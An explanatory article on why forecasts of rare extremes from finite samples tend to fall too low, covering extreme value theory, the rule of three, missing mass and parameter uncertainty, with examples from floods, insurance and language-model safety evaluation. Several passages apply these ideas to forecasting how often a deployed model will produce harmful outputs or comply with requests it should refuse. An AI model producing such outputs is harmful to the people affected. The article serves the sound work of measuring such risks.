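# Underestimation bias in forecasting rare extremes from finite samples, and how to measure it

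## What does it mean to forecast the worst case of a larger sample?

To forecast a rare extreme is to use a small sample to estimate the highest value that a much larger sample will contain. Suppose a developer tests a language model on 1,000 queries before releasing it to users, who send it 100,000 queries of the same kind. The developer has measured how close each test query came to producing some dangerous output, and wants to know how close the riskiest of the 100,000 will come. Floods pose the same problem. The Netherlands checks its sea defences against water levels as rare as once in 10,000 years, according to the World Meteorological Organization's technical report *Extreme value analysis*, but even the longer sea-level records usually cover at most 100 years.

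In both cases the answer lies outside the data, so the forecaster has to extend a pattern that the sample shows only in part. These forecasts are often too low, and when the shortfall is systematic rather than due to chance, it is called underestimation bias. Some methods overshoot instead, and a single method can do either, depending on how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme.

### Sizes, levels and maxima

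In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in language models. They measured how risk grew from the top 1% of 1,000 queries to the top 0.1%, then projected that growth to the top 0.001%, which is the riskiest query in 100,000.

The evaluation size m is the number of cases the forecaster has measured, and the deployment size n is the larger number of cases whose worst one is the target. The deployment ratio R = n/m measures how far the forecast reaches beyond the data. R is 100 in the opening example, and also when a 10,000-year sea level is estimated from 100 years of records. Other papers use much smaller or larger ratios. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30% of 7,725 paraphrased queries for evaluation and the other 70% for deployment, a ratio of a little over 2. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026),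 in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chat model that is tested on a million prompts and then receives ten billion in deployment, a ratio of 10,000. If one prompt in a hundred million makes this model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, the evaluation will probably contain no such prompt, and the deployment will contain about a hundred.

That example does not depend on users behaving differently after release. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so they differ only in number. This is a strong assumption, since real attackers adapt, but it isolates the effect of scale. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that, at present levels of use, behaviour that testers had almost no chance of seeing will occur often enough to matter.

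Two functions describe the tail, or rare end, of a distribution. The survival function S(x) is the share of cases whose value exceeds x. The one-in-n level Q(n) is the value that one case in n exceeds, so S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Among 1,000 measured cases, about ten should lie above Q(100) and about one above Q(1,000), while Q(100,000) will usually lie above them all. Hydrologists call Q(n) the "return level". The US Geological Survey's *100-Year flood* (2010) defines the 100-year flood as the flood with a 1-in-100 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year, which makes it Q(100) for yearly flood peaks.

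Q(n) is a fixed property of the distribution, while the deployment maximum, the highest value among the n cases that arrive, is random. For the standard exponential distribution, S(x) = e^(−x), Q(n) is log n (natural logarithm), so Q(100,000) is 11.5. In repeated samples of 100,000 cases, the maximum falls between 10.4 and 14.5 nine times in ten, and is somewhat more often above Q(n) than below it. Forecasters usually aim at Q(n) because it can be estimated, then check their forecasts against the maximum they observe.

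A forecast can therefore miss for two unrelated reasons. The Interagency Advisory Committee on Water Data's *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (1982), a manual for US government flood studies, calls them risk and uncertainty. Risk is the probability of a given flood in a given period, and anyone who knew the true distribution would know it exactly. Uncertainty comes from having to estimate that distribution from a limited record. More data and better statistics reduce the uncertainty but not the scatter of the maximum around Q(n), so a forecaster who knew Q(n) perfectly would still miss the maximum nearly every time.

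### A score for queries that have not failed

A single output from a language model either shows the dangerous behaviour or does not. If 1,000 test queries yield 1,000 harmless outputs, the results are all zeros, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from. Jones and colleagues therefore work with the elicitation probability p of each query, which is the chance that an output sampled in response shows the behaviour. For one specific wording, they can compute p from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. For a broader behaviour, such as giving useful instructions in any wording, they sample many outputs per query and count how many show it. Counting is less sensitive, since a hundred samples will not distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from zero.

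Suppose two models both pass the test without a failure. The first model's ten riskiest queries all have elicitation probabilities around one in a billion, while the second's range from one in 10,000 to one in 50. Their pass/fail records are identical, but we would expect the second model to fail sooner at scale, and the rise in probability among its riskiest queries gives a basis for estimating when. Hydrologists have this kind of information from the start, because they can measure a river's peak height every year even if it has never topped its levee.

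The probabilities themselves are awkward to extrapolate, because most of them crowd against zero and none can exceed one. The elicitation score stretches the scale:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For a query with p = 0.5, −log p is 0.69, and ψ is 0.37. For p = 0.01, −log p is 4.61 and ψ is −1.53. For p = 0.000001, −log p is 13.8 and ψ is −2.63. Higher scores mean higher risk, and ψ grows without limit as p approaches 1. Jones and colleagues chose this scale because they expected the tail of ψ to be close to a straight line when plotted as log survival against score. When p is around one in a million, an error of 0.1 in ψ changes the probability by a factor of about four.

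Jones and colleagues call the highest elicitation probability in a deployment the worst-query risk. It differs from the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure across the deployment. If all 100,000 queries had p = 0.00001, the worst-query risk would be 0.00001, but the aggregate risk would be about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast both, but the worst-query risk is the one that corresponds to the highest flood.

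### What extreme value theory supplies

Any guarantee about a region without observations needs an assumption beyond the data, which is the starting point of *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare high values, supplies a fairly mild assumption. The theory rests on two limit theorems, which do for extremes roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages.

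One theorem concerns maxima. Let M be the highest of n independent cases. For most familiar distributions there are a centring value b and a scale a > 0, both depending on n, such that as n grows

P((M − b)/a ≤ x) → exp{−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)}

If rescaled maxima converge to any limit other than a single point, that limit is a generalized extreme value distribution. The distribution is Gumbel when γ = 0 (where the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x))), Fréchet when γ is positive, and reversed Weibull when γ is negative.

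The other theorem concerns excesses, the amounts by which values pass a high threshold u. As u rises towards the top of the distribution's range, and with a scale σ that depends on u,

P(X − u ≤ σx | X > u) → 1 − (1 + γx)^(−1/γ), for x ≥ 0

This limit is the generalized Pareto distribution, and its γ is the same number as in the theorem about maxima. The result is useful because a forecaster can turn it round. If the threshold is itself a known level, say u = Q(100), then for larger n

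Q(n) ≈ u + (σ/γ){(n/100)^γ − 1}

and moderately rare values, of which the sample has some, lead to very rare ones, of which it has none. When γ = 0 the added term becomes σ log(n/100).

The forecast then depends on the shape parameter γ. The table applies the formula to three tails that have the same Q(100) and σ, with heights measured in units of σ.

| Tail | γ | Q(1,000) above Q(100) | Q(10,000) above Q(100) | Q(100,000) above Q(100) |
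|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter than exponential | −0.5 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| Exponential | 0 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Heavier than exponential | 0.5 | 4.32 | 18.0 | 61.2 |

On the exponential tail, each tenfold increase in n adds the same 2.30. On the light tail (γ = −0.5), the steps shrink, and the values never rise more than 2 units above Q(100). On the heavy tail (γ = 0.5), each step is about three times the one before. An evaluation of 1,000 cases reaches roughly the Q(1,000) column, where the light and heavy tails differ by a factor of three. A deployment of 100,000 corresponds to the last column, where they differ by a factor of more than thirty. A forecaster who assumes equal steps, as Jones and colleagues do when they use the Gumbel-tail method to extend a straight line through the highest scores, will forecast too high on the light tail and too low on the heavy one.

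A tail can also be lighter or heavier than exponential while γ is exactly zero. The normal distribution has a lighter tail. Its one-in-n level rises by 0.76 standard deviations from Q(100) to Q(1,000), then by 0.63 and 0.55 with each further tenfold increase in n. The lognormal distribution, whose logarithm is normal, has a heavier tail, and in its standard form the same steps grow from 11.7 to 19.2 to 29.9. Both belong to the Gumbel family in the limit, because the bending of their tails matters less the further out one goes. The theorems fix the form of the tail only in that limit, which a forecaster with 1,000 cases has not reached. Schwarzer and Niekum caution that the bending may still matter at the evaluation sizes they use.

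### Three meanings of bias

"Bias" stands for three different faults in this literature, and a forecast can have one without the others.

Mean bias, the standard kind of bias, is the difference between the average forecast over many evaluations, each with a fresh sample, and the target. If the average is lower than the target, the forecast has a downward mean bias.

A forecasting method has median bias if its forecasts are too low more than half the time or less than half the time, regardless of the size of the errors. Jones and colleagues use "bias" in this sense when they write that an unbiased method should underestimate in 50% of cases. Here, a forecast is an underestimate if it is below the deployment maximum that then occurs, and the fraction of underestimates is the share of forecasts for which this happens.

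Reliability bias occurs when future cases exceed a forecast level more often than the intended one case in n. The term comes from Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*. They fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to simulated records of 50 yearly values by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. One year in 200 should exceed the fitted 200-year level, but more than one in 100 did.

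*Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) gives a small example that separates all three. A forecaster draws ten values from an exponential distribution, fits the distribution by maximum likelihood, and estimates Q(100), the level that 1% of cases should exceed. The forecast is the sample mean times log 100, or 4.61. The sample mean is right on average, so the forecast has zero mean bias. Yet it falls below Q(100) in 54% of samples, because sample means from this skewed distribution are more often a little low than high. New values also exceed the forecast about 2.3% of the time instead of 1%, because errors in the two directions do not cancel. A forecast 20% too low raises the chance of exceedance from 1% to 2.5%, while one 20% too high lowers it only to 0.4%.

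A forecast can account correctly for the size of the larger sample and still be too low. The flood manual of the Interagency Advisory Committee on Water Data gives an example with 20 sites. The best estimate for each site, which is equally likely to be too high or too low, is that floods will exceed a given level 3 times per century, or 60 times across all the sites. The true total is about 90, because each estimate comes from a short record and floods at some sites exceed the level much more often than estimated.

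No single adjustment can remove all three faults. In the exponential example, multiplying the sample mean by 5.85 instead of 4.61 brings the rate of exceedance to exactly 1%, but the forecast is then 27% too high on average and falls below Q(100) in only about 27% of samples. Both of these figures compare the forecast with Q(100), and they would be different for the maximum of the next 100 cases, which is itself random. Jewson and colleagues accept this upward bias to get the right exceedance rate, and argue that being unbiased in the mean is neither necessary nor sufficient for an estimate to be reliable. They give the example of a government with 1,000 independent flood defences, each built to fail with a probability of 1% a year. The government will plan for ten failures a year, but it should expect more if the design levels were estimated by maximum likelihood.

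## Why does a finite sample show too little of the tail?

Without fitting a curve, the simplest forecast of the deployment maximum is the highest value in the evaluation. When the deployment is much larger than the evaluation, this forecast is almost always too low, whatever the shape of the tail.

### The highest value so far

Suppose that a developer scores m evaluation cases, that n deployment cases then arrive from the same distribution, and that no two scores tie. Put all m + n scores into one pool. The cases are independent and alike, so each has the same chance, 1/(m + n), of being the highest in the pool. Since n of them came from the deployment,

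P(deployment maximum > evaluation maximum) = n/(m + n) = R/(R + 1)

With m = 1,000 and n = 90,000, the probability is 90,000/91,000, or 98.9%. It is 50% when the deployment is the same size as the evaluation, 91% when R is 10, and 99.99% when R is 10,000.

Rich (1968), in *The Theory of Exceedances*, a report for NASA, applied the same reasoning to the wind at Cape Kennedy, which could blow over a vehicle standing on the launch pad. The strongest wind in the 17 years from 1950 to 1966 was 62 knots. The chance that this record would survive the next four years was 17/21, or 81%, so the past maximum was a reasonable guide to a future period that short relative to the record. Rich also showed that, on average, n/(m + 1) of n future cases exceed the highest of m past ones. For 1,000 evaluation cases and 90,000 deployment cases, that is about 90. The median is only 62. The mean is higher because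 in a few evaluations the highest score is unusually low, and hundreds of deployment cases exceed it.

Glick (1978), in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, checked the symmetry argument against weather data. The tenth value in a random sequence is equally likely to have any rank among the first ten, so it sets a new high with probability 1/10. The expected number of record highs in N values is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is 4.76 for N = 65. Glick counted record highs and lows in 65 years of Vancouver's monthly precipitation, reading each series forwards and backwards, and found an average of 4.77. The argument fails for athletics, where training has improved and athletes break records more often than it predicts. It would also predict too few records for a language model whose attackers learn from experience, and n/(m + n) would then be too low.

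The formula gives the frequency of underestimates but not their size, which does depend on the tail. For the standard exponential distribution, the highest of 1,000 cases averages 7.5 and the highest of 90,000 averages 12.0. For a bounded distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with S(x) = (1 − x)², the one-in-n level is 0.968 for 1,000 cases and 0.997 for 90,000. The evaluation maximum is an underestimate equally often for both distributions, but the error hardly matters for the bounded one.

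In evaluations of 1,000 cases, the maximum lies above Q(1,000) 63% of the time, so it is not a low estimate of the level for that sample size. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) proves that the share of a continuous distribution above the maximum of m cases averages 1/(m + 1), whatever the distribution. The forecast fails because it uses the extreme of m cases to predict the extreme of a deployment with n cases. Engineers face the same problem when they design for the worst event on record, and NIST (1994), the US standards institute, warns that for many phenomena future events must break the record.

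### Rare events are usually absent

Suppose an event, such as a particular kind of harmful output, has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance that a sample of 500 cases contains no such event is 0.999^500, or 61%.

| Events in the sample | Share of samples | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 1 in 500 |
| 2 or more | 9% | 1 in 250 or higher |

If an event's true rate is 1 in 1,000, the expected count in a sample of 500 cases is 0.5. The observed frequency is right on average, so it has no mean bias. But it has a downward median bias, because most samples contain no events, while the rest show at least double the true rate. A deployment of 50,000 cases will contain about 50 of these events, even when the sample showed none.

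One way to judge a sample is by its chance of containing the event at all. *On the reliability of estimated return periods for climate extremes* applies this approach to weather records and climate simulations. A century of independent yearly values has a 63% chance of including a year above the 100-year level, and a 1% chance of including one above the 10,000-year level. A forecaster needs about 3N cases for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-N event.

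The same calculation gives an upper bound when the count is zero. If each case has probability p of showing the event, then m independent cases all lack it with probability (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This is the "rule of three". With 1,000 clean cases, the upper bound is 0.3%. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or as high as 12 in 100. The authors called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique on the strength of one such series.

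The bound means only that if the true rate were above 3/m, fewer than 5% of evaluations of this size would find no failures. A larger deployment could still have many failures. For example, an evaluation of 1,000 cases with no failures cannot exclude a rate of 0.3% at the 95% level, and that rate would produce 300 failures among 100,000 cases.

The strength of the evidence from a clean result also depends on which harm rates are being compared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts that produces no harmful output. This result divides the odds on the higher rate by about 14 if the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only by about 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size can be informative about common harms but provide little evidence about rare ones.

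Using 3/m as the best estimate of the rate is also a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The 3/m bound is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of 0.15% with the old agent. Someone who had expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, would now put the risk at 0.022% on average. This estimate depends heavily on the prior belief, because 167 patients without a reaction are too few to show whether the new agent is about as safe as the old one.

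Using a high estimate for safety's sake can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate, the probability that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With the best estimate of 1/14,000, it was 5.3%, about three times as high. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance uses a similar bound, 3/m, to assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug reached the market, which can instead make them look more common than they are.

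Finally, the bound applies only to the population that the evaluators sampled. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms in 20 components. It gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, but notes that this limit is not guaranteed to hold for unseen classes of component.

### A rare kind of case

A finite sample can entirely miss a rare kind of case. Suppose that one query in 1,000 is of a rare kind, such as queries in a language few users share. A sample of 100 queries has a 0.999^100, or about 90%, chance of containing none of them. A deployment of 10,000 queries has a 99.995% chance of containing at least one, and contains ten on average. If these queries score higher than the rest, the highest score in deployment will probably come from one of them, but about nine in ten evaluations of 100 queries will include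 none.

A better statistical method can't solve this problem, as a comparison of two distributions shows. In the first, every score comes from the standard exponential distribution, and Q(10,000) is 9.2. In the second, 99.9% of scores do, and the remaining 0.1% come from the same distribution shifted up by 10, which raises Q(10,000) to 12.3. Nine in ten samples of 100 from the second distribution contain none of the shifted scores, so they are statistically identical to samples from the first.

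Any method that forecasts close to 9.2 for 95% of samples from the first distribution can forecast close to 12.3 for at most 5% of them, and so for at most 5% of the samples from the second distribution that lack the rare kind. Even if it succeeded on every sample that includes the rare kind, it would be right for only 14% of all samples from the second distribution. Adding 3 to every forecast as a precaution would make the forecasts too high whenever the rare kind did not exist.

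A sample of 100 that happens to contain one special query gives an estimated share of 1%, ten times the true share. A forecaster who knew the shape of both components and used that estimate would put Q(10,000) at 14.6 instead of 12.3. As with counts of rare events, most samples give estimates that are too low, and a few give estimates that are much too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum state that the problem has no solution for language models when a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones. In their analysis of straight-line forecasts, a kind of query missing from the sample has its own error term, which lowers the forecast. This condition matters because evaluators often know more than their sample shows. For example, they can deliberately test an unusual language if they know that some users write in it, but they can't test a kind of query nobody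 has thought of.

The zero-event bound limits how common an unseen kind of query is likely to be, but not how high its scores could be. After 100 cases without a special query, the evaluator can say that such queries probably make up less than 3% of the population.

Statisticians call the total probability of all the kinds unseen in a sample the "missing mass". The Good–Turing estimator, a standard estimate of it, is the share of the sample that consists of kinds seen exactly once. If all the common queries count as one kind, this estimate is 0 in 91% of samples of 100 and 1% in the other 9%. The true missing mass is 0.1% whenever the special kind is absent. The estimator is almost exactly right on average, but it is of little use to someone with only one sample.

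Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no estimator of the missing mass has a small relative error for every distribution. Their proof also uses pairs of distributions that can yield identical samples, here with missing masses in the ratio 7 to 5. They extended the result to the chance that a new case exceeds the sample maximum. A forecaster knows that this chance averages 1/(m + 1) over many samples, but no method of estimating it for a particular sample is accurate for every distribution.

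The theorem concerns guarantees and does not show that errors are usually large. In the proof, the probability of identical samples may be as low as 0.0002. Learning the missing mass becomes possible under further assumptions. The Good–Turing estimator works for power-law tails, and for the geometric distribution, estimating the single parameter is enough to calculate the missing mass. Mossel and Ohannessian see their result as justifying the regularity assumptions of extreme value theory.

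Counting unseen kinds is easier than forecasting their scores, but even the count can be predicted only a limited way beyond the sample. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, found estimators that predict how many new kinds will appear in a further sample, and proved that they work up to a deployment ratio proportional to log m, where m is the size of the original sample. No method can do better without further assumptions. Increasing the sample from 1,000 cases to a million therefore only doubles the ratio that a forecaster can reach. For longer forecasts, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) adds a power-law assumption about how the kinds are distributed.

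### When a few values hold most of the total

The observed frequency of a rare event is right on average, but some other natural estimates are biased when the tails are very heavy. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) studies one such estimate, of the share of a total that belongs to the top 1%, such as the share of a country's wealth held by its richest 1%. The usual estimate divides the sum of the top 1% of the sample by the sample total.

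They simulated values from a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.1, for which S(x) = x^(−1.1) above a minimum of 1. In the notation of extreme value theory, γ is 1/1.1, or 0.91. The true share of the top 1% is 0.01^(0.1/1.1), or 65.8%. They drew many samples of each size, using up to a trillion simulations, and calculated the usual estimate of that share for each one.

| Sample size | Mean estimate | Median estimate | Shortfall of the mean, in percentage points |
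|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.5% | 36.8% | 25.3 |
| 10,000 | 48.6% | 45.8% | 17.2 |
| 100,000 | 53.9% | 51.6% | 11.9 |
| 1 million | 58.1% | 55.6% | 7.7 |
| 10 million | 59.2% | 57.5% | 6.6 |
| 100 million | 60.7% | 59.4% | 5.1 |

The formula for the true share also shows why the shortfall shrinks so slowly as the sample grows. In this distribution, values above the one-in-1,000 level hold 53% of the total, but a sample of 1,000 will contain only about one of them, usually one of the smaller ones. Even values above the one-in-100-million level hold 19% of the total.

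An occasional sample contains a gigantic value, but this doesn't raise the average estimate of the top 1%'s share enough to offset the low estimates from other samples. The value counts toward both the top 1% and the total, so each further increase in its size raises the share by less, and the share can never exceed 100%. A sample mean has no such ceiling, so rare high estimates of the mean can offset the low ones.

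Taleb and Douady also proved that the estimate is too low on average at every sample size. The main step is to split a sample into two halves. The top 1% of each half, taken together, make up 1% of the whole sample, but the top 1% of the whole sample must hold at least as much. Pooling the halves therefore never lowers the measured share, and a similar inequality holds for the expected values. Since the estimate converges to the true share as the sample grows, it approaches from below. Measured inequality can therefore rise merely because a dataset covers more people.

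They conjectured that the bias shrinks roughly as the sample size to the power −0.1. That would cut it by a factor of 3.2 between the smallest and largest samples, but the means in the table imply a factor of nearly 5. They acknowledged that such slow convergence makes the rate hard to determine.

An exponent of 1.1 is an extreme choice. Published estimates are usually around 2, where the bias is weak, and Taleb and Douady defend 1.1 as a low value that the data can't exclude. They recommend estimating the exponent and scale first, then calculating the share from those. This replaces the error from missing values with any error in the fitted distribution.

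## Why can a fitted curve still put the extreme too low?

A fitted distribution lets a forecast exceed the highest value in the sample, but the forecaster has to estimate its parameters from the same sample. Forecasters usually estimate them by maximum likelihood and put the estimates into the formula for Q(n) as if they were the true values. Statisticians call this a plug-in forecast. Even with the right family of distributions, plug-in forecasts tend to have reliability bias, meaning that new values exceed them too often.

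### Ten values from an exponential distribution

The earlier exponential example, with ten values and Q(100), can be solved exactly for any m and n. The survival function is e^(−x/θ), where the mean θ is unknown, so the true one-in-n level is θ log n. The maximum likelihood estimate of θ is the sample mean θ̂, so the plug-in level is θ̂ log n, which equals the true level on average.

Now draw one new value. For a given sample, the chance that it exceeds the plug-in level is e^(−(θ̂/θ) log n), which equals 1/n only if θ̂ happens to equal θ. Across samples of m values, the ratio θ̂/θ follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/m. Averaging the chance over that distribution gives

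P(new value > θ̂ log n) = (1 + (log n)/m)^(−m)

Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, derive this formula for insurers. The true mean has dropped out, so the answer is the same for every exponential distribution. With m = 10 and n = 1,000 it is 1.691^(−10), or 0.0052, about five times the stated 0.001. A forecaster would expect one case above the level in a deployment of 1,000, and the average is 5.2. (With 1,000 measured values instead of ten, the excess almost vanishes.)

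As before, errors in the two directions do not cancel, because a level set too low can add many exceedances, while one set too high can remove at most the one expected per 1,000 cases. The sample mean is more than 30% too low in 17% of samples, and those samples account for about three quarters of all the exceedances.

For an insurer, an exceedance is a loss larger than its capital. European rules limit the yearly probability of insolvency to 0.5%, so the required capital is a one-in-200 level. By the formula, insurers that each set this level from ten past losses would fail at a rate of 1.4%. Gerrard and Tsanakas interpret this rate from a regulator's perspective, as the expected share of failures among many insurers that all followed the rule correctly.

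Heavier tails need not make this worse. The logarithm of a Pareto variable with a minimum of 1 is exponential, so a forecaster who fits a Pareto distribution with a known minimum gets the same 0.0052. Gerrard and Tsanakas show that any increasing transformation of the data leaves the exceedance rate unchanged. The number of unknown parameters seems to matter more than how heavy the tail is.

### Fitting fifty yearly values

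Jewson and colleagues tested twelve distributions that climate scientists use, including the generalized extreme value distribution. For each one, they simulated 5,000 records of 50 years and fitted the distribution to each record by maximum likelihood. Because they knew the true distribution, they could calculate exactly how often new values would exceed each fitted level. They averaged this probability over the 5,000 records, and ran the test three times to check that the averages were stable.

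For all twelve distributions, new values exceeded the estimated levels too often. The table gives the results for the normal and generalized extreme value distributions. The exponential column comes from the formula above, with m = 50.

| Stated level | Exponential (one parameter) | Normal (two) | Generalized extreme value (three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 36 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 82 | 1 in 74 | 1 in 59 |
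| 1 in 150 | 1 in 119 | 1 in 106 | 1 in 76 |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 154 | 1 in 135 | 1 in 89 |

The gap widens down each column, since an error in a parameter matters more the further the forecaster extends the curve.

Other ways of estimating the parameters hardly help. Jewson and colleagues also tried the standard unbiased estimate of the variance for the normal distribution. For the generalized extreme value distribution, they tried probability-weighted moments, a common alternative to maximum likelihood. Both were only very slightly better, because they still produce a single best estimate, and the underestimation comes from treating that estimate as certain.

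A forecaster could use such a table to report the fitted 200-year level as an 89-year level. But if the distribution's shape parameter is unknown, the forecaster can't know the right correction, because it depends on the parameter's true value.

### The shape parameter

Forecasters who fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the values above a threshold can also underestimate its shape parameter, γ. Belzile and Davison (2021), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, simulated samples of 20 to 50 such values and estimated γ by maximum likelihood. The estimates were usually too low, especially in the smaller samples, and some were far too low. Belzile and Davison found no similar pattern when fitting the generalized extreme value distribution to maxima.

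The fit overestimates the scale σ while underestimating γ. Within the range of the data, a tail with a slightly larger σ and a slightly smaller γ looks much like the true one, so the two errors partly cancel. Further out, the error from γ dominates because a scale that is 10% too high raises every forecast excess over the threshold by 10%, while the shortfall from a low γ keeps growing as the level gets rarer.

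Suppose, as an illustration, that the true values are γ = 0.2 and σ = 1, but a forecaster estimates γ = 0.1 and σ = 1.1. The table compares heights above the threshold. "1 in 10" means the level exceeded by one in ten of the values above the threshold.

| Level | True height | Fitted height | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1.23 | 1.28 | +4% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.92 | 2.85 | −3% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.56 | 6.43 | −15% |
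| 1 in 1,000 | 14.9 | 10.9 | −27% |

With 40 values above the threshold, the forecaster can check the fit over roughly the first two rows, where it looks excellent.

The resulting bias is small for short extrapolations. In a second simulation, Belzile and Davison generated 1,800 values to represent 20 summers of daily temperatures, then forecast the level for 100 summers, a deployment ratio of 5. When the data came from a generalized Pareto distribution, fits of that distribution to the highest 20 or 60 values put the level 2% to 4% too low on average. Generalized extreme value fits to maxima, also using the correct family, averaged between 2% too low and 1% too high. These averages exclude the highest and lowest tenth of the estimates, so occasional enormous forecasts do not affect them.

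The confidence intervals were a bigger problem. For a Pareto tail with γ = 0.1 and 60 values above the threshold, the true level should lie above the top of a 95% confidence interval in 2.5% of samples. It did so in 5.5% of samples when the interval came from the profile likelihood, which allows for asymmetric uncertainty. With intervals of plus or minus two standard errors, it did so in 18%, even though Belzile and Davison had computed those intervals on a logarithmic scale to reduce the problem. A more refined approximation to the likelihood brought the average error to within 1% with 60 values, but made the intervals about a quarter wider. With 20 values, its estimates were 1% to 3% too high on average.

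When the fitted family is only approximately right, forecasts can be too high or too low. Belzile and Davison also simulated normal and lognormal data, for which the best-fitting shape differs from its limit, γ = 0, in finite samples. For maxima of 45 lognormal values the best-fitting shape is 0.27, and for maxima of 9,000 it is 0.19. A curve fitted to the maxima of 45 values therefore has too heavy a tail, and its forecasts were 9% too high. For normal data the best-fitting shape rises from −0.14 to −0.06, and the forecasts were 3% too low. The direction of the error also depends on the method, since Pareto fits to the highest 20 values of the lognormal samples gave forecasts that were 6% too low.

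A Dutch study, *Uncertainties in extreme surge level*, found the same tendency in a harder problem, estimating the 10,000-year storm surge at the port of Delfzijl from 65 constructed records, each 116 years long. The generalized Pareto estimates tended to be too low and were sensitive to the threshold, which could not be chosen objectively from a century of data. The study's preferred method was to fit a generalized extreme value distribution to the highest surge of each storm season.

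### Averaging over the parameters

The exponential example also shows how to correct for uncertain parameters. Suppose ten values have a mean of 1, so the plug-in one-in-1,000 level is 6.91. If the true mean is 1.5, a new value has a one-in-100 chance of exceeding that level. If the true mean is 0.75, the chance is one in 10,000. Ten values are too few to rule out either mean, and a forecaster who gave the two means equal weight would put the chance of exceedance at about one in 200.

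A predictive distribution does this averaging over every possible value of the parameter. Each value counts according to how well it explains the data, multiplied by a weight that the forecaster assigns before seeing the data, called the prior. With a prior proportional to 1/θ, the averaged survival function for the exponential case is

S(x) = (1 + x/(mθ̂))^(−m)

Setting this equal to 1/n and solving for x gives the new level:

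x = m(n^(1/m) − 1)θ̂

For m = 10 and n = 1,000, the level is 9.95 times the estimated scale, while the plug-in forecast is 6.91 times the estimated scale. Averaged over samples, new values exceed the higher level exactly one time in 1,000.

The averaged distribution is a generalized Pareto distribution with γ = 1/m, here 0.1, even though every candidate in the average is exponential, with γ = 0. Far out in the tail, nearly all the remaining probability comes from the candidates with the largest means, so the mixture's tail probability falls more slowly than that of any single candidate.

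Gerrard and Tsanakas describe another way to reach the same level, which is to keep the fitted exponential distribution but use a rarer level from it. In this example, new values exceed the fitted curve's one-in-21,000 level one time in 1,000. They thought this approach impractical for insurance, because a regulator would have to set a different confidence level for every portfolio, depending on how much data it had. They recommended the predictive distribution instead.

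The result depends on the prior. Jewson and colleagues use the term "calibrating prior" for one chosen to make the stated exceedance probabilities match the actual frequencies, regardless of what the forecaster believes about the parameters. For some families, including the exponential, a known prior achieves this exactly. Changing the exponential's θ only rescales the distribution, and a forecast based on the sample mean rescales with it, so the same correction works for every θ. A similar argument covers the normal, lognormal, Gumbel and Weibull distributions, among others. For the normal distribution with 50 values, the correction raises the one-in-200 level from 2.58 to 2.71 sample standard deviations above the mean, an increase of only 5%.

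No such prior exists for the generalized extreme value distribution when its shape is unknown. Shifting or stretching the data leaves γ unchanged, so a correction that is right for one shape can be wrong for another. Jewson and colleagues resorted to trial and error:

- Averaging over location and scale, but fixing γ at its maximum likelihood estimate, left a large bias.
- Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for forecasters who want to avoid favouring particular values, did worse than maximum likelihood.
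- Giving all values of γ equal weight, and combining this with the exact prior for location and scale, worked best.

With records of 100 values, the last of these methods was close to perfectly reliable across the shapes tested. With 50 it was slightly too cautious in the main test, and with 25 it was noticeably less accurate. For some shapes, a simpler normal or Gumbel model predicted the 25-value records better than the generalized extreme value distribution that had generated them.

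The correction can be large. Jewson and colleagues applied it to 122 years of yearly maximum temperatures at De Bilt in the Netherlands, with an allowance for global warming. With a generalized extreme value distribution fitted by maximum likelihood, the 2018 heatwave had an estimated return period of 90 years in the climate of 2022. With their three preferred models, all using calibrating priors, the estimates were 34 to 52 years. Part of the difference comes from using other distributions, such as the normal, and the rest from accounting for parameter uncertainty.

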